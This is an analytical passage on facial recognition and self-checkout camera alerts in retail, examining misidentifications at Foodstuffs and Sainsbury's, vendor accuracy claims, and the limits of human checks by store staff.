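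In the best-known case, staff at the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua mistook a Māori woman for someone on the watchlist and "trespassed" her, which in New Zealand means ordering a person to stay off the premises. They did so even though she showed them identification, according to Consumer NZ.

Her identification should at least have given staff a reason to look again, but it may not have settled the matter. Foodstuffs' watchlist includes a name only if the listed person volunteered it or the store obtained it some other way. A shopper can use identification to show she isn't the person on the list only if the entry has a name. Otherwise, she has to persuade staff to doubt the match itself.

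Sagen cites a paragraph of the inquiry report that lists four causes of "a serious misidentification incident". One was the company's failure to check the watchlist for low-quality images before the trial began. The incident is probably the Rotorua one, although Sagen doesn't name the store. If so, at least one cause existed before the associates on duty saw the alert. A blurred watchlist picture makes a false match more likely and harder for staff to notice.

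The woman took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, claiming that the technology was discriminatory. No decision appears to have been published yet.

Her claim raises the question of whether error rates differed between ethnic groups, which the trial was poorly equipped to answer. Foodstuffs told Consumer NZ that it had collected no ethnicity data, for privacy reasons, so there is no ethnic breakdown of the people its staff misidentified. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data and AI ethicist, argued that staff could have noted a person's apparent ethnicity without asking. The nine misidentifications would have been too few for a comparison, but notes on apparent ethnicity for the hundreds of unconfirmed alerts might have been enough.

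The software's developers had not trained it on a New Zealand population, but training it on similar groups in Australia reduced the concern about bias, according to Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*, a law firm's reading of the inquiry report. The Commissioner still could not be completely confident that the technology had dealt with bias against Māori and Pacific people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) therefore calls for human checks to reduce the remaining risk. These checks are difficult for the two people, who may themselves find some groups' faces harder to tell apart.

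### Why the threshold rose

The system originally sent an alert when a comparison scored 90% or more. Foodstuffs raised this threshold to 92.5% during the trial, after two misidentifications, according to Simpson Grierson. The Commissioner then asked the company to review whether 92.5% was high enough. The stores now use 93%, half a percentage point more than he had recommended.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner described the first increase in the match threshold as a way to reduce misidentifications while "managing down the 'computer says yes' risk", meaning automation bias. A higher threshold gives staff fewer wrong matches to accept, but it doesn't necessarily make them more careful with the wrong matches that remain, which will tend to be the closest lookalikes.

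The percentages are easy to misread. Foodstuffs calls 93% an "accuracy level", and the Commissioner's announcement describes the threshold as a likelihood that the images match. Simpson Grierson's term, "comparison score", is safer, because the percentage measures how similar two images are, not the chance that a match is right. Staff in the trial confirmed about seven alerts in ten, but they should have confirmed at least nine if a score of 90% meant a 90% chance of a correct match. An associate who is told that the system is "93% accurate" could easily trust a match too much.

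The headline figures combine alerts from before and after the change, so they don't show how much the higher threshold improved precision. They also can't show how many listed people walked in without triggering an alert.

### Nine errors, 13 or 117

The number of known errors grew as more people examined the trial. In September 2024 Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification, and four other cases in which staff learned who the customer was only by talking to them. Consumer NZ pointed out that those four people were also misidentified, which made five. It also objected to dividing the errors by all 1,747 alerts in the company's early count. Staff had approached only about half of those people, and a wrong match is unlikely to be discovered if nobody speaks to the shopper. Five errors in about 875 approaches is one in 175. With Scarlatti's later count of nine errors, the rate is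 about one in 97.

Sagen argues that the real number could be as high as 117, based on a page of the Commissioner's full report. On her account, the 117 alerts fall into these groups:

- In up to 13, staff approached someone without two people having verified the match, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person.
- In 31, staff approached the person, but their notes did not record whether the match was right.
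- In 73, the notes left unclear both whether the match was right and whether anyone approached the person. (Sagen lists these as 70 and three.)

Only the first group contains confirmed failures, and "up to" suggests that even its count is an estimate. The group includes both misidentifications and breaches of procedure, such as when an associate skips the second check but approaches the right person. This could explain why the group is larger than Scarlatti's nine.

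The other 104 alerts have unclear records. Sagen first describes all 117 as potential failures but later calls them "117 alert verification process failures", which goes further than her own breakdown supports. But her complaint about record-keeping is sound. Two people may have checked each of those 104 matches properly, but there's no way to confirm it from the notes, and an associate who has made an embarrassing mistake has a motive to write little.

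The range matters for judging the check. Taking about 870 approaches as the total, nine errors is 1%. If all of the first two groups were wrong approaches, there would be 44, or 5%. If every one of the 117 was, the share would be 13%. That last figure requires every unclear note to hide an approach to the wrong person, which is very unlikely. But the first section's invented weighting, in which a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a missed theft, required 95% precision before an accusation. The known errors meet that standard comfortably, the middle figure falls just short of it, and the worst case is well below it. (Many approaches are milder than an accusation, so a lower standard might do for them.)

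None of these counts includes cases where staff confirmed a wrong match and then only watched the shopper. The shopper would not have known, and staff would have had no chance to discover the mistake.

Guards who rely on memory without facial recognition also misidentify people, and Foodstuffs North Island gives this as a reason for using the software. But according to a passage of the inquiry report that Sagen quotes, the evaluator judged that facial recognition most likely increased the overall chance of a false approach because staff approached more people. Staff could therefore have stopped more innocent people even if a smaller share of their approaches were mistaken.

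### Whether it reduced harm

Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harm in the trial stores by 16%. Serious harm means assaults, verbal abuse and other aggressive or disorderly conduct. According to the company's 2026 assessment, facial recognition prevented about 115 such events during the trial. Scarlatti attributed around half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to deterrence. On those figures, staff made about 15 approaches for each serious event that an approach prevented.

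The original plan was to compare the trial stores with their own past and with stores that did not use the technology. Sagen, citing the inquiry report, explains that the second comparison failed because the other stores stopped reporting regularly. That left mainly a comparison over time, in stores that were not chosen at random.

That makes it hard to separate the system's effect from everything else that changed. If the company picked stores after an unusually bad period, for example, incidents would probably have fallen anyway. Extra guards or publicity about the trial could also have reduced them. Better recording, on the other hand, would make the system look less effective than it was. Trial stores had to document an incident before they could put someone on the watchlist, so staff had a new reason to report events they might once have ignored.

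Consumer NZ questioned the size of the claimed effect. Foodstuffs first estimated that the system had prevented 130 incidents of assault and abuse in 25 stores, but it had reported only 130 such incidents across all 320 of its stores in the six months from October 2023 to March 2024. The final estimate is similarly puzzling, because if the 115 prevented events were a 16% reduction, about 720 would otherwise have happened in the 25 stores. Scarlatti may have used a broader category, fuller records or both. Foodstuffs refused to give Consumer NZ the figures that might have explained the discrepancy.

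Scarlatti has continued to estimate the effect since the trial. According to Foodstuffs North Island, by the beginning of July 2026 Scarlatti estimated that the system had prevented about 369 serious incidents in total, a 13% reduction, and had led to 23% less shoplifting and 31% fewer breaches of trespass notices. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, the system prevented about 16 serious incidents a month during the trial and 12 a month afterwards. The deterrent may be wearing off as offenders get used to the cameras, or the difference may be noise in the estimates.

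The Commissioner accepted that the system had been effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the 16% figure is much less certain than it appears. Scarlatti is independent of the stores' management, although Foodstuffs paid for its work. Its evaluation covers the cameras, signs, watchlists and staff responses together, so it can't show how much the two-person check contributed.

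### The same rule in other shops

Other retailers are adopting similar arrangements. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, uses the same software and cited the North Island results in the privacy assessment for its own trial, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. The hardware chain Bunnings finished installing the software in its New Zealand stores in July 2026 and plans to start using it in Australia in February 2027. In Australia, two members of its retail crime team will have to confirm a match before anyone acts, according to Biometric Update's *Bunnings picks Vix Vizion for Australian facial recognition rollout*.

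Bunnings' Australian watchlists, however, will each cover a whole state or territory rather than a single store, so a store can recognise someone who was violent at another branch. But most people on a state-wide list will never visit a given store, and each adds another face that an innocent shopper there might resemble. At the same threshold, Bunnings' checkers should therefore expect more false matches than an associate at Foodstuffs, and false matches will probably make up a larger share of their alerts.

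## Sainsbury's and Facewatch: innocent shoppers sent out after an alert

In 2026, staff at four London branches of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's ordered innocent shoppers to leave after facial recognition alerts. Sainsbury's and its supplier, Facewatch, blame human error in the store and say that the software had correctly recognised someone else. If they are right, the mistake came after the match, when staff looked for the person in the picture and picked the wrong one. Checking the match more carefully would not then have helped, even if two people had checked it, as at Foodstuffs North Island.

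### Who decides at each step

Facewatch runs a shared database of suspected offenders for more than 125 retail businesses. Store staff and guards supply most of the entries and don't need a police report or conviction to add one. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post that draws on a 2022 complaint to the ICO, describes an entry as a photograph, the date of the incident, a short summary, and a name if known. Facewatch chooses which entries to check each store's camera images against, partly by distance. At the time of the complaint, the radius was eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. An associate can therefore receive an alert about someone nobody in her store has met.

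When a shopper walks in, two Facewatch algorithms compare the face with the watchlist in turn, and a human reviewer then checks the result. If the match passes, an alert goes to devices in the store, where a trained manager is supposed to review it before anyone acts.

| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Adding someone to the watchlist | Store staff, who report the incident, and Facewatch, which runs the database | Whose face the cameras look for |
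| Matching | Facewatch's algorithms, then its reviewer | Whether the store gets an alert |
| Reviewing the alert | A store manager | Whether to act |
| Approaching someone | The manager, other staff or guards | Which shopper has to leave |
| Correcting a mistake | Facewatch for the database, Sainsbury's for what its staff did | Whether to delete an entry, apologise or compensate |

On paper the store manager has real authority, but she has to decide both whether the alert is right about the person who came through the door and whether the shopper now at the till is that person. In their statements about the four cases, the companies mention that alerts are reviewed but do not explain how staff should check that they have the right shopper.

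Sainsbury's began its trial in September 2025 at two stores, Sydenham in London and Oldfield Park in Bath, and later added five more in London, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*. By early July 2026 more than 55 stores had the system, and the company planned to add about 150 more by Christmas.

### Warren Rajah

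Warren Rajah, a 42-year-old technology worker, was shopping at the Elephant and Castle branch when three members of staff told him to leave. SmarterArticles adds that one of them looked back and forth between a phone screen and his face, then nodded to her colleagues. Staff took his shopping from him and directed him to Facewatch.

Facewatch asked the shopper for a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport, then told him that its database held "no incidents or alerts associated with [him]", according to Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated*. Sainsbury's said that the system had detected an offender entering the store but that staff had approached the wrong man. It apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

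If the detail about the phone is correct, somebody did compare the picture with his face and still got it wrong. If two of the three people present simply acted on the third one's nod, the three did not each check the match.

Reports differ on when this happened. IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners* gives September. 24tv.ua's *Британський супермаркет призупинив ШІ-сканування облич після помилки з покупцем*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article, gives September 2025. Another IBTimes UK article gives January 2026, and Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* gives February.

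September is almost certainly wrong, because only Sydenham and Oldfield Park had the system then. Elephant and Castle got it in the expansion that Sainsbury's announced in January 2026. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*, which follows the BBC's February report, describes the launch there as recent. The incident therefore happened in January or early February 2026. The September date probably comes from a confusion with the start of the trial.

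### Matt Arnold

On 6 August 2026 Matt Arnold, a 46-year-old comedy promoter, was at a self-checkout in Sainsbury's East Dulwich branch with drinks and snacks for a comedy night. He had scanned everything, tapped his Nectar loyalty card, and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Instead, two managers told him they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week, and tried to walk him out.

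Arnold insisted on leaving by himself. He asked the managers to keep his trolley for a friend, who came in about five minutes later and paid for the same items, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*. Sainsbury's apologised the next day, sent £150 in vouchers, and paused the system at that store while it retrained staff. Facewatch later confirmed to TechRadar (*Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*) that live alerts had resumed there by mid-October.

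On his way out, Arnold saw his own face on an overhead monitor with a red circle around it. If the alert concerned another man, as the companies say, it is not obvious why the screen marked Arnold. The monitor may have circled every face it detected, as many phone cameras do, or someone may have marked him after the managers picked him out. The software may also have matched him wrongly. The companies could settle this by letting an outsider see the alert, but for now their word is the only evidence that it was correct.

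Arnold complained that people "listen to what the machine tells them to do without thinking about the consequences", which sounds like automation bias. But on the companies' account the alert had nothing to do with him, so staff cannot simply have obeyed it. It is more likely that a correct alert convinced them an offender was in the store, and they then settled on someone who looked plausible.

### Two more shoppers in the autumn

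Two more cases followed that autumn. On 24 October two employees at the Canada Water branch told Oleh Sinkevych, 44, to leave and refused to explain why. On 7 November staff at the Bromley branch approached Monia Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal cancer who was shopping with her husband. Several guards escorted her out, and staff told her she was banned for life. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's took ten days to apologise to her. Sainsbury's offered Sinkevych and Indge a £150 voucher each, and both declined.

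Facewatch again said the system had "correctly flagged the individuals it was looking for", but added that "we share responsibility" for making the human check work. In August it had said only that its technology was not at fault.

Sinkevych complained to the ICO. No official body appears to have published a finding on any of the four cases by the end of November 2026.

### Finding the person in the photograph

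The last step is harder than it sounds. The software compared one face with a list, but the associate has to take one picture and find that person among everyone in the shop.

As an invented example, suppose 100 other shoppers are in the store and an associate glancing at the picture would mistake one stranger in 100 for the person in it. On average, one innocent shopper would look like the offender to the associate, and the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes the alert is correct. If the offender has already left, anyone the associate picks is innocent.

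Alerts at Sainsbury's can stay visible on staff devices for up to an hour, because a manager may be busy when the alert arrives and some people take a long time over their shopping. But if a shopper leaves after ten minutes, his picture can stay on the device for another 50. The reports do not give the age of the alert when staff approached Arnold or any of the others.

Time can't have been the only problem, however. The shoplifter in Indge's case entered at the same time as she did, according to Head Topics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life*, an automated summary of a Daily Mail article. When two people enter at the same time, staff can approach the wrong one even if they respond to the alert immediately. Head Topics reports that Facewatch is developing "visual references", such as clothes or bags, to show staff which person an alert refers to.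 This suggests that existing alerts don't show such features clearly enough.

Staff could also have used what they saw at the till. Arnold's scanned trolley did not prove he was innocent, because the watchlist concerns past behaviour and a known thief may pay for his shopping on another day. But it should have lowered their confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of ordinary shoppers would scan a full trolley and a loyalty card, but only 10% of listed offenders would. A manager who began by thinking it equally likely that Arnold was or was not the offender should then have put the chance at one in eight:

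10 / (10 + 70) = 12.5%

The loyalty card might also have given her a name to compare with the watchlist entry, if the entry included a name. Arnold was standing still, waiting for a member of staff, so the managers had time to look at the entrance footage before they spoke to him. His offer to leave the trolley for a friend was another reason to check.

### When the watchlist itself is wrong

Some innocent people end up on the watchlist. In April 2025 staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. He had bought one £7 packet of cat treats, and CCTV confirmed that he had paid. Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old from Chester, had to file a formal request for his data to learn that someone had wrongly linked him to a theft at Home Bargains, another discount chain. SmarterArticles describes both cases.

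A manager who compared Long's face with his photograph would have been right to confirm the match. Looking more carefully, as Arnold's managers needed to do, could not have cleared Long. To protect him, the manager would have needed to know what evidence the entry was based on and to have the authority to question it.

The software can also match the wrong face. In an earlier case, staff at a Manchester shop searched a teenage girl and threw her out. The campaign group Big Brother Watch attributes the case to the technology itself, and says staff told the girl she was banned from shops across the country.

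### What the 99.98% counts

Sainsbury's responded to the complaints partly by citing Facewatch's accuracy rate of 99.98%. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that the figure covers the two algorithms and Facewatch's human reviewer, but not what happens after an alert reaches a store device. If the companies are right about the four removals at Sainsbury's, such cases don't affect the figure, however many there are. It also doesn't count wrong watchlist entries such as Long's, because the software recognised the right face.

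It is also unclear what the 99.98% is a percentage of, which matters because accuracy per scan can be very different from accuracy per alert. In the Foodstuffs trial, about 226 million face scans produced 1,742 alerts, and staff did not confirm 534 of them. Even if all 534 were false matches, the software wrongly flagged only about one scan in 423,000. A vendor could call that 99.9998% accuracy, although staff did not confirm 31% of the alerts.

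Facewatch says its 99.98% figure comes from live retail testing. According to IBTimes UK, it told reporters that the remaining 0.02% is a tolerance band that further checks filter out before alerts reach staff, not a genuine misidentification rate. This is hard to reconcile with the description of 99.98% as the result after human review. If the figure already includes that review, it isn't clear which further checks remain. If it doesn't, it describes an earlier stage than the alerts managers see. To make the figure checkable, Facewatch would need to publish the number of cases it tested, how it determined the correct result in each, and how many errors of each type it found.

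Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026. It is tempting to multiply:

297,433 × 0.0002 ≈ 59

If 0.02% of alerts were wrong, Facewatch would have sent 59 wrong alerts in six months across all its customers. That is not an estimate of wrongful removals, because the 0.02% may not be a share of alerts, and Facewatch denies that it measures misidentifications. Staff would also dismiss some wrong alerts, or only watch the shopper.

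The number of mistakes could also be higher than 59, because each of the other 297,374 alerts could still lead staff to the wrong person, or to someone who should never have been on the list. If staff picked the wrong shopper after one in 1,000 of those alerts, they would make about 297 mistakes, and Facewatch's accuracy rate would still be 99.98%.

A useful figure would be the share of approaches in which staff stopped the wrong person. Sainsbury's logs the misidentifications that people report, but the true number may be higher.

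### The companies' case and the campaigners' case

Sainsbury's presents the system mainly as protection for its staff. Its *Putting safety first* (2026) cites a survey by the shopworkers' union Usdaw in which nearly four in five retail workers had experienced abuse, threats or assault. It also cites the British Retail Consortium, a trade body, which counted about 1,600 incidents of abuse and violence a day across the UK, up from 455 in 2019–20. A system that warns staff when a violent person walks in could be valuable to them.

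The evidence that the system reduces crime is weaker. Sainsbury's reports that the theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour it logged fell by 46% at the first two trial stores. Police-recorded shoplifting in England and Wales, a different measure, fell by only 4% in the year to March 2026, so the national trend is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. But two stores are a very small sample, and the company does not appear to have published a comparison with similar stores that had no cameras.

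Sainsbury's also said that 92% of identified offenders did not return. Gazzetta.gr's *Βρετανία* reports that by November a Sainsbury's spokesperson was saying that eight in ten people added to the system do not come back to reoffend. The effect may have weakened as the system spread, or the two figures may measure different things. Neither figure measures how many offenders would have stayed away anyway or went to another shop instead.

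Big Brother Watch objects to scanning everyone in order to find a few offenders. Its director, Silkie Carlo, called the expansion "a shameful decision that treats customers like suspects", and the group argues that people barred by watchlists have no due process or effective right of appeal. The group has a strong point about redress. Rajah had to send his passport to Facewatch, which held no record of him, because the people who had made the mistake would not explain it. Facewatch replies that data protection law requires it to verify a person's identity before it discloses anything, and that it deletes the documents immediately. That may justify the identity check, but it does not explain why the store sent him to Facewatch.

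The regulator has so far accepted the system in principle. The ICO (2023) found areas of concern, but after Facewatch made changes, it concluded that the company had a legitimate purpose for using people's data. The changes it described included focusing on repeat or serious offenders and adding safeguards for vulnerable people. These changes affect who goes on the watchlist, and would not stop staff from approaching someone who isn't on it.

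Mistakes at the last step may soon have worse consequences. On 23 October Facewatch began testing a platform that compiles incident reports and CCTV footage into case files for participating police forces, according to SmarterArticles. In July the Guardian reported a plan to alert police directly, in an average of four seconds, when the system recognises someone from the most serious watchlist entries. An officer who arrives after such an alert will also have to work out which shopper it concerns.

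### Is "human error" enough of an explanation?

"Human error" may well be the right description of the last thing that went wrong, and knowing that helps in choosing a remedy. A higher match threshold can prevent false matches, but it would not have helped Rajah if the match was right and staff approached the wrong man.

It is much weaker as an explanation of why the same thing happened in four stores. The staff were different each time, but they all worked with the same kind of alert and had to find its subject in a busy shop. Nor is there any sign that anyone would have approached these four shoppers without an alert. The companies tell the public that people check every alert, and they rely on that check to make the system safe, so when the check fails, the system has failed, even if the software worked. A later section covers who should bear the blame.

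In the companies' defence, four known errors may be a small share of the alerts that Sainsbury's staff handled in 2026. Sainsbury's could support this argument by publishing its log of misidentifications alongside the number of times staff approached shoppers.

Sainsbury's has so far responded mainly with training, giving managers at Elephant and Castle more of it after the Rajah case and retraining staff at East Dulwich after Arnold's. The next two mistakes happened at other branches, which may not have had the same training. But even a well-trained manager can't tell from a picture whether the person has already left, or what coat they are wearing if the picture doesn't show it. Alerts stay visible for an hour. Sainsbury's could shorten that time, or require staff to follow the person on CCTV from the entrance before they approach anyone. Facewatch's planned pictures of clothes and bags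 would also give managers more information.

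## Self-checkout cameras: alerts about unscanned items

At Sainsbury's, staff who received a correct alert still had to find the right shopper. A self-checkout alert concerns whoever is at the till, so the attendant knows whom to approach. Her difficulty is working out whether the shopper stole something, made a mistake or did nothing wrong, often while she is also needed at other tills.

### How the software spots a missed scan

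In the older method, the till compares the weight in the bagging area with the stored weights of the scanned products. An unscanned item triggers an alert, but so does a scanned one if its stored weight is out of date. *Self Checkout*, a guide from ECR Retail Loss, a research group of retailers and manufacturers, warns that weight checks can cause many false interventions.

An overhead camera films the scanning area, and software tracks each product that crosses it. If a product goes from basket to bag and the till registers no sale, the system sends an alert. Early versions produced many false alarms and misses, but suppliers claim newer ones are much more accurate.

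An alert about an unscanned item doesn't show why the item wasn't scanned. ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) lists products that a British grocer's staff found unscanned when they checked shoppers who had used handheld scanners. The most common were reusable carrier bags, and a camera may not be able to tell whether a bag came from the shop or from home. The most costly were 20-packs of Budweiser, and the retailer blamed the missed scans on packaging with several barcodes.

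Some losses don't produce this kind of mismatch. A shopper who weighs grapes as onions still registers a sale, so detecting the switch requires software that recognises the product. Most missed-scan detection also isn't built to catch "walkaways", in which a shopper leaves with the goods after a payment fails, according to Convenience Store. An attendant who assumes that no alert means everyone has paid will miss these losses.

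### What happens before the attendant arrives

In May 2025, Tesco introduced alerts that go to the shopper first, like those in the Scandit system described earlier. When the software detects a missed scan, the till replays the moment on screen, according to the BBC's *Tesco shoppers mock 'VAR'-style cameras at self-checkout* (VAR is football's video assistant referee). The shopper also sees a message that the last item "wasn't scanned properly", with a request to remove it and try again, according to The Grocer.

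By the time the shopper sees the alert, the retailer has set the system's sensitivity and the software has classified an item as unscanned, but no employee has looked at the footage. The alert's wording also expresses no uncertainty, whereas some of Rite Aid's face-match alerts described a match as "PROBABLE". However, the shopper is the first person to review the alert and often knows what happened.

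If the shopper doesn't correct the mistake, the system may lock the till and call the attendant. A retailer that uses this setting has decided in advance that an unresolved alert is enough to stop a sale. The attendant can check the bag, or the replay if she has it, and then add the item or release the till. She can't undo the delay or the impression the stop made on people in the queue.

The attendant is the first employee to decide whether to treat an alert as a checkout problem or a suspected theft, because a manager or guard normally comes only if she escalates it. The manager may have only her account and the replay to go on. If she accuses the shopper over a doubtful alert, she starts an argument before the manager arrives.

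Lidl installed a similar system in two London stores, where the replay appears before the shopper can pay, according to Retail Gazette's *Lidl follows Tesco in rolling out ‘checkout VAR’ to tackle shoplifting* (2025). Tesco said its version made checkout "quicker and easier" but gave no checkout times to support this and did not say how many stores had it. Shoppers mostly joked about it online, though some said they would stop using self-checkouts. Those reactions don't show what shoppers did afterwards.

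### Which alerts are left for staff

On-screen prompts led shoppers to correct themselves in more than 80% of cases, according to the University of Leicester. This is the best figure for how often shoppers do so, and it comes from a 2026 study of 39 retailers. ECR Retail Loss commissioned the study, and Matt Hopkins, a professor of criminology at the university, led it.

This means most cases can end without an attendant having to judge anyone's intentions. Some of the 80% may still have been attempted thefts rather than honest mistakes, because a thief who sees a replay of his own hands may also decide to scan the item.

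But the cases that remain are not a random sample. In this invented example, the system sends 100 prompts, and the till calls the attendant whenever the shopper doesn't rescan an item:

| What happened | Prompts | Shopper corrects it | Left for the attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest missed scan | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Attempted theft | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| False alarm | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 18 |

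Only 10% of the prompts are false alarms, but they make up 10 of the 18 calls that reach the attendant, or 56%, because shoppers who did nothing wrong have nothing to correct. Thefts also rise from 15% of prompts to 28% of calls, so an attendant might reasonably think that someone who ignored a prompt is more likely to be a thief, but 28% is still nowhere near enough to justify an accusation.

Retailers could let shoppers dismiss a prompt by confirming that nothing is missing. This would spare innocent shoppers the wait, but some thieves would use it too. Either way, a retailer needs to measure precision separately for the prompts and for the alerts that reach staff, because precision can be high for the prompts but low for the alerts.

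### Walmart and "NeverSeen"

Walmart began using cameras from the Irish company Everseen in 2017. HuffPost's *Self-Checkout Headaches May Be Putting Walmart Workers Too Close To Shoppers* (2020) describes how the system looked for items that shoppers had bagged but not scanned, then alerted a self-checkout host. By 2020 the system was in thousands of stores.

That year a group of anonymous employees complained to management that the system missed thefts and flagged innocent behaviour. One worker told Wired that people inside the company sometimes called it "NeverSeen", according to Slashdot's *Walmart Employees Are Out To Show Its Anti-Shoplifting AI Doesn't Work*. The false alarms mattered more than usual during the covid-19 pandemic because each one could bring a host close to a shopper needlessly.

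The group filmed its own tests. In one, a phone placed on the scanner set off an alert, and the till told the shopper to wait for help, according to the technology site KnowTechie. In others, the system did not react to mock thefts worth $100 in total.

The video is good evidence that the software could make both kinds of error, but it doesn't show how often these errors happened in normal use, because the employees chose tests to expose the software's faults. The employees called themselves "Concerned Home Office Associates", according to Retail Systems' *Walmart Digital Eye Cameras at Checkout Come Under Fire* (2022). The name suggests that at least some of them worked at headquarters and didn't answer alerts themselves.

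Walmart replied that the complaints were a non-issue, according to the headline of Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*. Counting alerts and checking a random sample of them could have settled the dispute. Workers also said that colleagues who had taken their concerns to managers were rebuked, according to Slashdot's *Walmart Employees Complain Its Anti-Shoplifting AI Is Buggy, Inaccurate, and Dangerous*. If so, the company was discouraging the reports it needed to find out how often the system was wrong.

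Everseen now sells a system that prompts the shopper first. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* claims that this "Soft Nudge" clears over 80% of missed scans without staff, and that stores using the system have 30% fewer staff interventions at self-checkouts. These are the seller's figures for its customers in general, not for Walmart. The 80% figure agrees with Hopkins's study, but the two may not be independent. Everseen says 11 of the world's 20 largest grocers use its products, and some of them may have taken part in the study.

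### What retailers have counted and what they have estimated

Much of the research on self-checkout losses comes from ECR Retail Loss, and companies that sell to retailers help pay for it. Adrian Beck, an emeritus professor at the University of Leicester, carried out its 2018 study in a project with Checkpoint Systems, a retail technology supplier, according to ESM Magazine. Everseen gave additional grants for his two 2022 studies, a survey of retailers and a survey of self-checkout staff. NCR, which makes self-checkouts, gave an additional grant for a design study, *Self-Checkout Loss*, by Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues (2020). The staff survey's finding that attendants want more alerts suits Everseen, which sells them, though the funding doesn't make any of these studies' findings wrong.

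According to the University of Leicester, missed scans occur in 1% to 4.8% of self-checkout transactions and cost an average of €2.50 each. The alert rate is a different measure, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed scans the cameras don't notice. Neither figure covers the rest of an attendant's work. In ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), 62% of staff said that age checks came up many times an hour, and 56% said the same of weight alerts.

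Estimates of how much loss is deliberate vary enormously:

- Self-checkout staff put it at 51% on average.
- Retailers, mostly represented by their loss-prevention departments, put it at 48% in the survey by Beck (2022), in *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail*.
- Individual retailers in the 2026 study gave figures from 6% to 80%.

A range that wide suggests that nobody can reliably tell how much of the loss is theft. The figures are also shares of the money lost, not of the alerts. If thieves tend to take expensive items, theft will account for a smaller share of missed scans than of losses. Trade press reports can also confuse theft with total losses. The Grocer reported that loss "through theft" rose by 22% in the year after retailers installed self-checkouts, but the university's summary gives 22% as the rise in store losses of all kinds.

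Staffing figures are more reliable, since attendants know how many tills they watch. The ECR Retail Loss staff survey received 6,170 usable responses from nine large retailers, and 59% of respondents usually worked alone. Of those who worked alone, 38% had seven or more tills, although retailers in the 2018 study thought five or six was right. Among all respondents, 63% said they could not cope with their tills or could cope only when it was quiet. Of staff with one to four tills, 47% said they could cope, compared with 26% of those with nine or more.

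The survey did not time individual checks. It recommended that retailers start recording how often each type of alert occurs and how long shoppers wait for an answer.

### One attendant, eight tills

To estimate how many alerts one person can inspect, suppose an attendant oversees eight tills for a four-hour shift (all the numbers here are invented). Two of the hours are quiet, with 160 transactions each, and two are busy, with 320 each. In every 100 transactions, 20 raise an alert she has to deal with, including age checks, and each takes 45 seconds to inspect properly. She also spends 20 minutes an hour answering questions, fixing jammed tills and giving other help.

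| | Quiet hour | Busy hour | Busy hour, shopper prompted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 160 | 320 | 320 |
| Alerts for the attendant | 32 | 64 | 51 |
| Minutes needed to inspect them all | 24 | 48 | 38 |
| Minutes available | 40 | 40 | 40 |

She reaches her limit when the inspections fill the time available:

transactions per hour = seconds available / (alerts per transaction × seconds per check) = 2,400 / (0.20 × 45) ≈ 267

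That is about 33 transactions per till per hour. Checking all 64 alerts in a busy hour, at 45 seconds each, would take the attendant 48 minutes, and she has 40. She could let the queue grow, or she could clear some alerts from her handset without looking, which takes perhaps five seconds each. To keep up, she would have to clear at least 12 this way, since 52 × 45 + 12 × 5 = 2,400 seconds.

The last column assumes that five of the 20 alerts per 100 transactions are for missed scans and a prompt to the shopper resolves four of them. The attendant then has just enough time to inspect the rest, though many of the camera alerts among them may be false.

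In practice she would probably start clearing alerts sooner, because they come in clusters. Four tills calling at once is too many even in a quiet hour. And the arithmetic only shows when she has to cut corners, not when doing so becomes a habit. Staff get little feedback that might stop it. A shopper at a locked till complains immediately, whereas missing stock often shows up only at an annual count, with nothing to connect it to the alert she cleared. (A later section covers research on how people respond to repeated and false alerts.)

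Retailers can look for this habit in their own records. One interviewee in the 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss complained of attendants "hiding behind a podium" and clearing alerts remotely, and said it was possible to count remote cancellations and compare stores. A high count would show where to compare the cleared alerts with the footage, but it would not prove carelessness, since an attendant can sometimes see from a distance that nothing is wrong.

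The 2018 study also has direct evidence that quick checks may miss many errors. Shoppers at some stores scan as they go with a handheld device, and software selects some of these shoppers for staff to check a few of their items. Five retailers carried out 17 million of these checks and found an error in 2.88%. In another exercise, every item was checked in nearly 20,000 randomly chosen baskets at one retailer, and 43.4% of the baskets contained an error.

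Much of that gap is expected. If one item in a basket of 30 is unscanned, a random check of five items will find it one time in six, which would reduce 43.4% to about 7%. Staff still found fewer than half as many errors as that, even though the software was supposed to select riskier shoppers. The comparison is rough because the retailers and baskets differed, and some errors were items scanned twice, which a short check can easily miss. But an attendant who glances at the top of a bag and sees nothing wrong has little evidence that everything was scanned correctly.

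### Fewer alerts or more losses

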